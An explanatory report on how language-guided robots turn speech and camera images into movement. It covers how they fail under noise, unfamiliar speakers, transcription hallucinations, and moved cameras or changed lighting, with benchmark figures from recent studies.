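# Robustness of Language-Guided Robots under Noisy or Unfamiliar Conditions

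## How a language-guided robot turns words and images into movement

A language-guided robot takes spoken or written instructions, whereas an older industrial robot follows a program that an engineer wrote for one job. Cameras supply images of the room, and software uses these and the instructions to work out the robot's movements. Current systems use large neural networks trained first on text and images, then on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced this approach in July 2023 with its RT-2 model. By November 2026, it was reporting a pilot in which humanoid robots sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

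Robustness means how well a language-guided robot keeps working when its inputs are poor or its surroundings are unlike those in its training. Most published measurements come from research models doing tabletop tasks in simulation, which differ considerably from work in a real kitchen with a person present. A fault can occur anywhere between the microphone and the motors. Suppose someone in a kitchen says to a humanoid robot, "bring me the white pill box by the kettle."

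### From the microphone to the plan

The microphone turns the changing air pressure of speech into a sequence of numbers, thousands per second. A speech recogniser turns that sequence into text, ideally the nine words the person spoke.

Some robots have no separate speech recogniser. Google's developer page *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists text, images, video and audio as inputs to the company's planning model, and only text as its output. Sound can therefore go straight into the planner, which saves a step but may leave no transcript for a person to check afterwards.

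The planner is a language model or a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text and outputs text). It receives the request and the camera images, splits the request into steps, and passes each step to another program. For the pill box, the steps might be "walk to the counter", "pick up the white box next to the kettle" and "carry it to the person in the chair". The robot has not moved yet, because the planner outputs only words or a function call (a short structured message that tells another program what to run).

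In Google's programming guide *Robotics with streaming*, the programmer opens a session that lasts for the whole task and streams video frames, audio or text into it as they arrive from the robot's sensors. When the model selects an action, it sends a function call. The programmer's code runs the action on the robot and returns the result, which the model uses to select the next action. Google tells programmers to mark physical actions as "blocking" so that the model waits for the robot to finish before choosing again. Otherwise, the model could send a command to grasp an object while the robot is still crossing the kitchen.

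### From the plan to the motors

The step "pick up the white box next to the kettle" now goes to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Many VLAs also take in the robot's posture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA small enough to run on the robot itself, with text, images and numerical readings of the robot's body as inputs. The output is also numerical.

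Those numbers mean different things on different robots. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting an on-robot Gemini model to a humanoid, describes one arrangement on the Unitree G1, which has two arms and many-fingered hands. Two cameras in the robot's head, one ordinary and one wide-angle, supply the images. The VLA also receives the joint positions of the upper body, the tilt and heading of the torso, and the height of the robot's base. It returns target angles for the arm and hand joints, and a walking speed and heading for the lower body.

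These targets are still too coarse to drive motors, so a separate motor controller converts them into commands for every joint while keeping the robot upright. On the G1, engineers trained this controller too, using reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score).

The VLA predicts an action chunk, a short series of movements, rather than one movement at a time. In *CLIFT*, a chunk covers 1.6 seconds, and the model replans only after the robot has finished it. Chunks suit large networks, which are slow to compute, and they tend to give smoother motion. However, new pictures cannot change the plan until the chunk ends. If someone slides the pill box along the counter just after a chunk begins, the hand keeps moving toward the old spot for up to 1.6 seconds, although the motor controller continues to correct the robot's balance.

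New camera images then go to the VLA, which computes the next chunk, and to the planner, which has to determine whether the step is complete. A planner that mistakes a failed grasp for a successful one will send the robot across the room with an empty hand. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how Google measures this ability by having the model sort video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. In the company's own evaluation, the model chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the rival models Google tested, though this figure counts a near miss between neighbouring bands the same as a gross error. On a related test, finding the moment when a key event happens (such as when to stop pouring coffee), Google reports 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

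### How engineers train a VLA

Engineers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on a very large collection of images and text. The model can link the word "kettle" to pictures of kettles of many shapes, but it has no output for moving an arm. Engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which for robots consists of demonstrations. Most commonly, an operator steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements.

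Learning from such recordings is called imitation learning. The network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes them until the network's output resembles what the operator did. In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over all recorded moments, of

−log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)

Here *o* is what the robot's sensors recorded at that moment, ℓ is the instruction, and *a* is the chunk of movements the operator carried out next. The policy π_θ is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, and it gives the probability of each possible chunk. The quantity shrinks as the policy assigns more probability to the operator's actual movements. It therefore measures resemblance to the operator and does not directly measure whether the pill box arrived. The average includes only recorded moments.

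Designers differ over how the network should express a movement. RT-2 divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps and writes the result as a string of symbols, much as a language model writes words. If one dimension spans 10 centimetres, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The π0 model, which the company Physical Intelligence announced in late 2024, outputs continuous values up to 50 times per second, which suits fast and delicate work better.

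The training data come from several sources. The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes training on public text, images and video, along with recordings from three different robots (a pair of tabletop arms called ALOHA, a two-armed Franka robot and the Apollo humanoid). The team reports that its training method let one robot perform tasks that appeared only in another robot's recordings. Some newer systems start from a network that predicts future video instead of a vision-language model, according to *HuGe* (2026), which calls them world-action models. They also learn from robot demonstrations.

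### One model, or a planner above a VLA

In an end-to-end design, a single network takes the whole request and the images and returns movements. RT-2 worked this way, and so does OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024 that many researchers use in their experiments. This design has no hand-over between separate parts where information could be lost. But long tasks are hard for a single network, and engineers have no written plan to inspect when something goes wrong.

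The alternative puts a planner above the VLA. The Gemini Robotics Team gives the example of a request to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, chooses suitable clothes, and passes on an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", without needing joint angles. The VLA then breaks this instruction into pieces of a few seconds each, for which it doesn't need the forecast.

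The planner passes only a sentence to the VLA, so any detail the planner omits is lost. If it shortens the kitchen request to "pick up the white box", dropping "by the kettle", a VLA facing two white boxes cannot tell which one was meant. But an engineer can log, read and block the sentence the planner sends. The designs also overlap somewhat, since the VLA in Gemini Robotics 1.5 can itself write short intermediate phrases ("move the gripper to the left") before it moves.

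Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family is a current example of the layered design. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced three models on 30 July:

- Gemini Robotics 2, the main VLA. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body; this one controls the whole of it, including the legs.
- Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner. ER stands for "embodied reasoning". It talks with the user, plans tasks that last several minutes and tracks their progress.
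- Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, the smaller VLA for robots that must work without a network connection. Engineers can fit it to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

In Parada's example, a person asks the humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and sets it down. The pill box errand has a similar structure.

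Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) states that ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and forbids using ER 2 in safety-critical work. On-Device 2 combines the technology of Gemini Robotics 1.5 with Gemma, Google's family of small models. Outside developers can use ER 2, but only selected partners have the two VLAs, so independent researchers can test the planner far more easily than the models that move the arm.

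Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026 and kept this division of labour. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, still lists a main VLA, an embodied reasoning model and an on-device VLA. The changes are mostly in training. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model, generates thousands of simulated trials from a scene recorded by real cameras, and engineers combine these with real demonstrations. DeepMind claims success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

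The new version also adds a method that reviews the robot's reasoning during movement to avoid hazards, according to Infobae, which describes Argon as supervising the robot's decisions. How Argon shares that work with the embodied reasoning model is unclear from the published accounts. The system now runs on cloud servers, so commands reach the robot with a delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica.

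### Noise, novelty and how testers measure them

Noise is anything that degrades a robot's inputs or outputs. For example, a boiling kettle can drown out the word "white" in a spoken instruction. Steam on a camera lens is also noise, as is a worn joint that makes the robot's hand tremble.

A situation is novel when it differs from those in the training data, even if the sound and picture are clear. For example, the pharmacy may switch from square pill boxes to round ones, or the owner may move to a flat with a different kitchen. The Gemini Robotics Team groups such differences by what the robot must adapt to. A new tablecloth or lamp changes the scene, "Fetch my tablets, the white ones" changes the wording, and a box lying on its side requires a different grasp. An unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar room combines all of these difficulties.

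Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The difference can be in how often situations occur as well as in which ones occur. For example, if nearly all the demonstrations took place in daylight but the owner takes her pills at night, the distribution has shifted, even if a few demonstrations were recorded in the evening. Noise can occur without a shift. If a fan hums in every training recording, a kitchen with a humming fan is noisy but familiar, and a silent kitchen would be a shift.

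To measure how a particular difference affects a robot's performance, testers introduce it deliberately, as a controlled change called a perturbation. For example, they might move the kettle 20 centimetres to the left, leave everything else alone and repeat the request fifty times. When the Gemini Robotics Team compares models on real robots, it alternates between them on the same workstation, so that a change in the light or a worn gripper affects all of them alike. Repeating tests is much easier in simulation, where the team ran over 90% of its evaluation trials during development. It found that simulated and real tests ranked models in much the same order. This supports using a simulator to choose the better of two models, but it is weaker evidence that a model's success rate in simulation will match its rate in a real kitchen.

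The usual measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task as the test defines it. If the pill box reaches the person in 45 of 50 trials, the success rate is 90%. A tester who counted every successful grasp, even when the robot later dropped the box, would report a higher rate for the same trials. Some papers instead report a progress score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks and is not comparable to a success rate. The same robot's success rate can also differ widely between tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, using the same five-fingered hand, had a success rate of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in.

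A model can do well on its training distribution and badly off it because training minimises average error over the recordings, and many different policies can fit those recordings equally well. Suppose the white pill box stood to the left of the kettle in every demonstration. A policy that locates white pill boxes and a policy that reaches to the left of kettles would both match the operator's movements, and they would score equally well in any test that keeps the same arrangement. If the box is moved to the right, only the first policy still works, but the engineers could not have determined from the training score which of the two they had.

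A vision-language model's earlier training reduces this problem for words and pictures, because it included many examples of kettles. No comparable collection of recorded arm movements exists. Google DeepMind lists tasks outside the training distribution as a known limitation of On-Device 2. Unless engineers add a separate check, a policy of this kind computes a chunk of movements for any picture it receives, however little that picture resembles the ones in its training.

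## Speech recognition in noise and with unfamiliar speakers

One wrong word can make a robot fail a task even when its cameras, planner and motors work properly. *RobustVLA* (2025) describes a test on a real robot in which a speech recogniser transcribed instructions spoken in dialect, in unusual word order or with irrelevant remarks mixed in. Transcription errors led the robot to put a cup "beside" the table.

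### From sound to text

The recogniser first cuts the microphone signal into short overlapping slices and computes the energy at each frequency in each slice. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download, processes 30 seconds of sound at a time. Its encoder network condenses the spectrogram, and its decoder network writes the text piece by piece. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next piece, based on the sound and the text so far.

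In mild noise, the words already transcribed help the decoder recognize the next one. If a clatter covers half of "kettle", the words "pill box by the" make "kettle" more likely than "metal". But when the sound carries almost no information, the decoder's output depends mostly on which words tend to follow one another.

### What distance, echo and motors do to the signal

Engineers describe noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

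SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −2 dB the noise has about 1.6 times the power of the speech.

In open air, a voice loses three quarters of its power, or about 6 dB, each time the distance to the robot doubles. If the noise at the robot stays the same, a voice with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB at one metre has a ratio of about 3 dB at four metres. Indoors, the walls reflect some of the lost sound back as echo, which blurs each speech sound into the next and affects short consonants most. If a second person is talking, their voice covers the same range of pitches as the instruction, and the recogniser may transcribe it as part of the request.

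A robot also makes its own noise, called ego-noise, and its motors are usually much closer to the microphones than the person speaking is. On wheeled robots and arms, the usual sources are motors, fans, drivetrains and rolling parts, according to *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition via Annotation-Free Adaptation and Pretrained-Model Transfer* (2026). Legs add footsteps, which are short bangs spread over many frequencies. Footstep noise depends on the floor as well as the robot, so it changes when a humanoid steps from tiles onto floorboards. Poor design can add to the problem. The humanoid robot NAO has its microphones near its cooling fans, as *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026) points out.

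### Word error rate, and why it does not measure danger

Testers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They line up the transcript with the words the person actually spoke, then count the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N spoken words,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a nurse tells a robot, "please do not lift the patient", so N is 6. If the transcript omits "please", the one deletion gives a WER of 1/6, or about 17%. If it omits "not" instead, the WER is the same, but the robot receives an order to lift the patient. WER gives every word the same weight, so it does not measure how dangerous an error is. It can also exceed 100%, because the number of inserted words has no limit.

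*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo et al., 2026) shows that a small rise in word error rate (WER) can accompany a large rise in unsafe output. The researchers added noise to 272 simulated medical consultations, transcribed them with Whisper and had a language model turn each transcript into a medical note. Only the noise changed between runs. Mild, steady background noise raised the WER by just 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, which was 13.6% with clean recordings. In one transcript, "I don't see that larger circular rash" lost its "don't". In another, the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb became three or four steps. A language model scored the notes for safety against a reference that physicians had checked, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

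Some testers use a stricter score that counts only errors in medical terms. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) builds one from lists of diagnoses, procedures and drugs. This score catches the change from "intravenous" to "intranasal", an error the paper reports in crowd noise. It would still miss the nurse's lost "not", because that word is on none of the lists.

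### Error rates by noise level

Moser and colleagues tested six recognisers that handle German on 99 artificial emergency dialogues, overlaid with noise from traffic, crowds, chatter or the inside of an ambulance. Compared with the quietest setting, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 18 dB, the word error rate was 0.4 percentage points higher at 13 dB, 1.8 points higher at 8 dB, 6.2 points higher at 3 dB and 19.6 points higher at −2 dB. *The Talking Robot* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Whisper with an artificial voice. The character error rate was 5.4% at 10 dB, 7.6% at 5 dB, 35.8% at 0 dB and 64.5% at −5 dB.

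So errors stay low over a wide range and then climb steeply. In the distance example above, they are low when the speaker is one metre away and start to climb at four. An owner who has only seen the robot demonstrated at arm's length would have little warning of this.

Both curves come from synthetic speech, which probably makes the recognisers look more accurate than they would be with real speakers. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared real recordings of English-speaking children with synthetic child voices reading the same words. Whisper's word error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real ones.

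Speech recognisers make many errors on real recordings from care settings, even without added noise. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings* (Yu, Vergez and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's general transcription service on about 4,000 stretches of speech. The word error rate (WER) was 26% for clinicians' home visits and 19% for phone calls with research staff. For stretches of four to eight words, about the length of an order to a robot, it was 39%. *EgoEMS* (2025), which presents a set of emergency-care recordings, found similar error rates when it compared four recognisers on only ten samples. The best of them, Gemini 2.5, had a WER of 31%.

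Fewer tests use actual robots. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) reports one with an encouraging result. A person spoke from about a metre away to Teleco, a robot prepared for the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. The character error rate was 6.7% whether the robot stood still or kept rotating, and 7.2% with loud background noise from loudspeakers. A hand-held microphone without the robot gave 7.9%. But the test used only one person's speech, and it did not cover footstep noise because the robot moved only by rotating on the spot.

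The choice of recogniser matters as much as the noise. Tay and colleagues simulated microphones 4, 8 and 16 metres from people reading English aloud, and the average word error rate (WER) of seven recognisers rose from 4.1% to 15.8%. Most of that rise came from one product, Deepgram's Nova 2, without which the average at a distance would be 6.6%. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), echo added 2.3 percentage points to the WER of the largest Whisper model but 15.5 to that of the smallest, which is a problem for robots that have to run the recogniser on their own limited hardware.

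*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compares seven recognisers on clean and noisy meeting recordings, and most of the errors are missing words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) has the closest recent figures for voice assistants and dictation, and covers consumer products on quiet and whispered English. In quiet speech, Gemini with default settings had a word error rate of 6.9%, and Meta's product had 9.5%. Whispering, a rough stand-in for the speech of someone too weak or breathless to speak up, revealed differences between products that had looked equal.

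| Test | Recogniser | WER, easier condition | WER, harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and distant microphone, Tay and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Near and distant microphone, Tay and colleagues | Nova 2 | 6.0% | 71.0% |
| Clean and noisy meetings, *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| Clean and noisy meetings, *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* | GPT-4o Transcribe | 39.3% | 47.0% |
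| Quiet and whispered speech, *Beyond Word Error Rate* | GPT-Live | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Quiet and whispered speech, *Beyond Word Error Rate* | Zoom | 7.4% | 34.7% |

Noise also impairs language models that take in sound directly, as Google's robot planner does. *RSA-Bench* (2026) tested such models with up to four added sources of everyday noise. Step-Audio 2's WER rose from 3.9% with no added noise to 66.7% with four sources, and Qwen3-Omni's rose from 1.7% to 557%. A WER that high means the model wrote several times more words than were spoken.

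The studies disagree about background voices. Moser and colleagues found that chatter was almost harmless and that train station noise did the most damage. Jiang and colleagues found background speech far more harmful than steady noise. When one patient complained of an ankle ache, the transcript also included a question about blood in the stool and a mention of metformin, a diabetes drug. The results probably differ because restaurant chatter blurs into a murmur, whereas a clear second voice contains words that the recogniser can transcribe. A television in a patient's room would be more like a clear second voice.

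### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes hallucinate, writing fluent sentences with no basis in the audio. The best-known study of this is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024). According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), *Careless Whisper* tested the Whisper recogniser on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection centred on people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke). About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these hallucinations, 38% were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

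The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses or a weak voice, and a care robot would meet people who pause for a long time while looking for a word. Tay and colleagues tested pauses directly by inserting three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between pieces of speech. This raised the average WER of their seven recognisers from 19.9% to 87.6% for English conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% for sentences read aloud.

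Recognisers can also invent text when speech is cut off. One recogniser, given a clip that ended after "so Putin took the", completed the sentence with made-up political commentary. In a robot, a recogniser that adds a plausible ending to half an instruction is more dangerous than one that returns nothing.

WER can't be calculated for clips without speech, because N is zero, so testers count how often the recogniser outputs any text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports a test in which Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3% of speech-free clips, often producing repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% on another set of clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. The gap between the two figures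 shows how much the rate depends on the choice of sounds. Neither figure is comparable to the 1% in *Careless Whisper*, which used recordings of people talking.

Later recognisers still write text when they hear only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so on 25.2% of noise-only clips, and Fun-ASR on 29.3%. The paper's own model, which was trained to estimate how uncertain the sound is, did so on 4.5%. Aparin and colleagues cut Whisper's rate from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the network's internal signals as it ran, which slightly reduced its accuracy on real speech. These are large improvements, but a robot that listens all day hears many sounds that are not speech, and writing text for even a few per cent of them would regularly produce false instructions.

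Engineers can also put a speech detector in front of the recogniser to keep silence from reaching it. But if the detector is too strict, it cuts off the ends of sentences, and the recogniser again completes a partial instruction.

### Accents, age and speech impairments

Speakers unlike those in the training data can raise error rates as much as loud noise does. In English, Tay and colleagues found word error rates of 2.2% to 6.8% for accented speakers and 0.2% to 2.9% for older speakers, but 18.2% to 29.4% for children. The result for older speakers is less reassuring than it looks, because the English group included people as young as 50. In Mandarin, older speakers had character error rates of 18.6% to 52.6%. Independent annotators who listened to samples from the whole benchmark had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech was clear enough for a person to understand.

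*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four downloadable recognisers on recordings chosen with robot users in mind. Word error rates (WERs) were 9% to 18% for non-native speakers of English and 26% to 32% for people with cerebral palsy or ALS (a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those for speech). They were 33% to 58% for storytelling and memory tasks by people with dementia and a comparison group. The highest rates, 170% to 668%, were for children with a cleft lip and palate, whose recordings included many single words. Much of this error was text that the recognisers invented. The team also found that difficulties add up when they coincide, for example when a person with an impaired voice speaks in background noise.

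Speech recognition accuracy can differ by race as well as by disability and age. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, reports that commercial recognisers made disproportionately more errors for Black speakers.

Some researchers remove the recogniser and train the VLA on speech. Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, did this with π0.5, a successor to π0, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The robot started moving after 109 milliseconds instead of 324. Success on one group of tasks was 86.0% with voices from the training set and 84.8% with new accents. With a simpler version of the training, which did not separate what the model learned about voices from what it learned about the tasks, success fell from 69% to 38% on new accents. A recogniser followed by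 the ordinary π0.5 reached 95.0%, but the paper calls this comparison a "text oracle", which suggests that the model received the correct wording and that the figure excludes recognition errors.

*VLAS* (2025) reports the opposite ranking in a different simulator, where a VLA trained on spoken commands outperformed text-based VLAs that relied on a separate speech recogniser. The paper attributes this to the recogniser's poor performance on robot commands. The two results are hard to reconcile from the figures alone. Nan and colleagues used synthetic voices and added no noise, so their result is little evidence of how a system would perform with real patients on a ward.

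### Remedies and their limits

**Microphone arrays.** With several microphones, a computer can work out a voice's direction from differences in arrival time, then combine the signals so that sound from that direction adds up and the rest partly cancels. *Lend me an Ear* (2026) mounts the array on a robot arm, which turns toward the voice, finds the speaker's face and moves the microphones close to it. In tests at −5 to 10 dB, WER improved most for the noisiest recordings. An array cannot easily separate two voices coming from the same direction, and the arm is not free to move toward a voice while it is holding a patient's drink.

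**Noise suppression.** Removing noise from audio before recognition can make recognition less accurate. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) added hospital noise to 500 mock consultations and ran four recognisers with and without a popular noise suppressor. The suppressor made the results worse in all 40 comparisons. For Whisper with background noise at 10 dB, the error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. They suggest that modern recognisers have already learned to handle noise, and that the suppressor removes details of speech they rely on. Other suppressors might still help, since the study tested only one, but engineers should measure the error rate of the suppressor and recogniser together rather than judge a suppressor by how clean the audio sounds.

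Ego-noise, the sound a robot makes as it moves, is even harder to handle because a fixed noise model fails when the gait or the floor changes. The robot could stand still to listen, but not while it is lifting someone.

Training the recogniser on noisy speech avoids the need for a separate noise suppressor. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), a study of Javanese and Sundanese, this helped most at low SNR. However, it made the smallest Whisper model less accurate on clean speech in one set of results, where the WER rose from 60% to 65%, while at 0 dB it fell from 101% to 91%.

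The decoder's probabilities can serve as a confidence score for each word, and a programmer can have the robot hold off acting when the score is low. How low the score must be to justify a question is a separate problem. The scores also miss some errors. A fluent invented phrase can score well because each word follows naturally from the one before. A deleted word has no score because it isn't in the transcript. If "not" disappears from the nurse's sentence, the five remaining words may all have high scores.

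Combining recognisers can reduce errors. *Sommelier* (2026) combined three and cut the word error rate from 6.26% to 3.92%, with about three times the computing time. But if all three miss the same quiet word, their agreement doesn't show that the transcript is correct.

The robot can state what it is about to do and wait for approval. If it missed the "not" in a nurse's command not to lift a patient, it would ask, "I will lift the patient now, yes or no?", and the nurse could immediately spot the mistake. People are good at correcting errors they can see. In *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (2025), human speakers caused more recognition failures than synthetic voices but had the highest final success rate because they restated failed commands more clearly.

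A spoken trigger word is a weaker safeguard. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) acts only on commands that end with "execute", and it halts at "STOP". The word "execute" confirms that the speaker has finished, but the speaker never learns how the system transcribed the command. Three people gave the arm 30 commands each, and mean accuracy was 97.9%. With so few speakers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91.9% to 100%.

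Read-back takes time, which an emergency may not allow, and a person with dementia or poor hearing may agree to a sentence they did not follow. Short answers to the read-back are also among the hardest speech to recognise. On English clips of fewer than six words, Tay and colleagues' seven recognisers had WERs between 38.7% and 73.9%. The clinical review cites tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", meaning yes and no, wrong more than 90% of the time. A button avoids this problem for anyone able to press it.

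Read-back may also miss errors when a VLA takes speech directly. Nan and colleagues' model outputs only movements, so a second program would have to produce the read-back, and that program could recognize the sentence correctly even if the VLA did not.

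## Poor images and moved cameras

A robot given the right instruction can still fail because of its camera images. A VLA receives each image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (for red, green and blue), and a change in those numbers can change the movement it computes. In most published tests, moving the camera reduces performance far more than blurring the image or changing the light, even though the image from a moved camera looks fine to a person.

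### What reaches the policy

Darkness lowers every pixel's value. Cameras compensate by amplifying the signal, which also amplifies the small random error in each pixel and produces the grain seen in night-time photographs (sensor noise). Where a lamp reflects off the kettle, glare pushes the pixels to their maximum value, and no later processing can recover the detail there. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours and softens the edge between the pill box and the counter. Steam shifts the whole picture toward the same pale grey.

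All these faults leave the pill box in the same place in the image. Suppose a policy has learned to reach a certain distance in a certain direction when a box appears at a certain place in the image. If enough of the box's outline survives the blur, the hand still goes to the right spot. Moving the camera leaves the outline sharp but shifts it in the image, so the same rule sends the hand to the wrong spot.

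Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, trace the problem to a conversion that the policy has to learn without being told about it. The images show the scene from the camera's position, but a standard VLA outputs movements measured from the robot's base. For a displacement of the hand, the conversion is

Δp_base = R · Δp_camera

Here Δp_camera is the displacement in the camera's frame, Δp_base is the same displacement in the robot base's frame, and R is the rotation between the two frames. The policy does not receive R as an input. If the camera never moves during training, the network can learn a single fixed R.

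Suppose someone then swings the camera 15° around the robot, and the policy keeps using the old R. A reach of 40 centimetres ends about 10 centimetres from the box (2 × 40 × sin 7.5°). The robot can try to correct the error using new images, but every correction goes through the same outdated conversion. Li and colleagues report a drop in success as large as this error would suggest. On RLBench, a set of simulated tasks, π0 trained from a single viewpoint succeeded 65.3% of the time from that viewpoint and 6.3% after a 15° turn, although the camera could still see the whole scene.

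### How LIBERO-Plus tests vision

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, compared ten models under controlled changes to LIBERO's 40 simulated tasks. The benchmark has seven kinds of perturbation:

- the position, distance or angle of the external camera
- the colour and direction of the light, its highlights and its shadows
- the textures of walls, floor and table
- the clarity of the image, which the benchmark calls sensor noise
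- the objects on the table and where they lie
- the arm's starting pose
- the wording of the instruction

According to the supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus*, the camera moves back to as much as twice its original distance, shifts around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turns on the spot by 2° to 10°. The "sensor noise" consists of artificial fog and four kinds of blur. It does not include the random grain of images taken in a dark room, so a good score in this category is weak evidence of how well a robot would work at night.

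A program generated 14,000 altered tasks. The researchers removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, leaving 10,030. Removing them makes differences between models easier to see, but a success rate on the remaining tasks does not measure how often an ordinary change would make a robot fail.

The table gives success rates for six of the ten models under the visual perturbations. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that computes a chunk of movements at once and also uses a camera on the robot's wrist.

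| Model | Unchanged | Moved camera | Changed light | New background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% |

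These figures come from the paper's first analysis. Its results on the final 10,030 tasks differ by a few points, and the conference supplement repeats those final results. OpenVLA-OFT scores 56.4% with a moved camera, 88.7% with changed light and 75.8% with image noise, and π0 scores 13.8% with a moved camera. For both models, a moved camera remains the most harmful of the four visual changes. (A changed starting pose did about as much harm as a moved camera, while rewording the instruction mattered less, partly because some models ignored it.)

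In the conference abstract, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a drop "from 95% to below 30% under modest perturbations". That description is fair for part of the range. Small changes can do serious damage, as the 15° turn in RLBench shows, but moving the camera 75° around the table is hardly modest.

The sample of ten models is also less varied than it appears, because four are OpenVLA or versions of OpenVLA-OFT, and a fifth, RIPT-VLA, is built on OpenVLA-OFT. Still, models from other families, such as UniVLA and π0, have the same weakness.

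The supplement adds a small test in which a real robot picked up cookies. Its success rate fell from 66.7% to 26.7% with a moved camera, 26.7% with a new background and 33.3% with image noise. A new background was one of the mildest changes in simulation, but here it was as harmful as moving the camera. The rates at each level of severity are all multiples of 20%, which suggests about five trials per condition, too few to rank the perturbations. Still, the results cast some doubt on whether a policy unaffected by new backgrounds in simulation will be unaffected by them in the real world.

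### The black-frame test and the wrist camera

Several models lost only about 10 percentage points when the light changed. Fei and colleagues replaced the camera images with black frames to test whether these models had learned to handle changes in lighting or were barely using the images.

When every image was black, success fell to nearly zero. A policy replaying a memorised movement would have performed the same as before, so the movements depended on the images. The team then blacked out only the external camera, and three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials using the wrist camera. These figures may understate how useful the wrist view can be, because the models had never been trained with one image missing.

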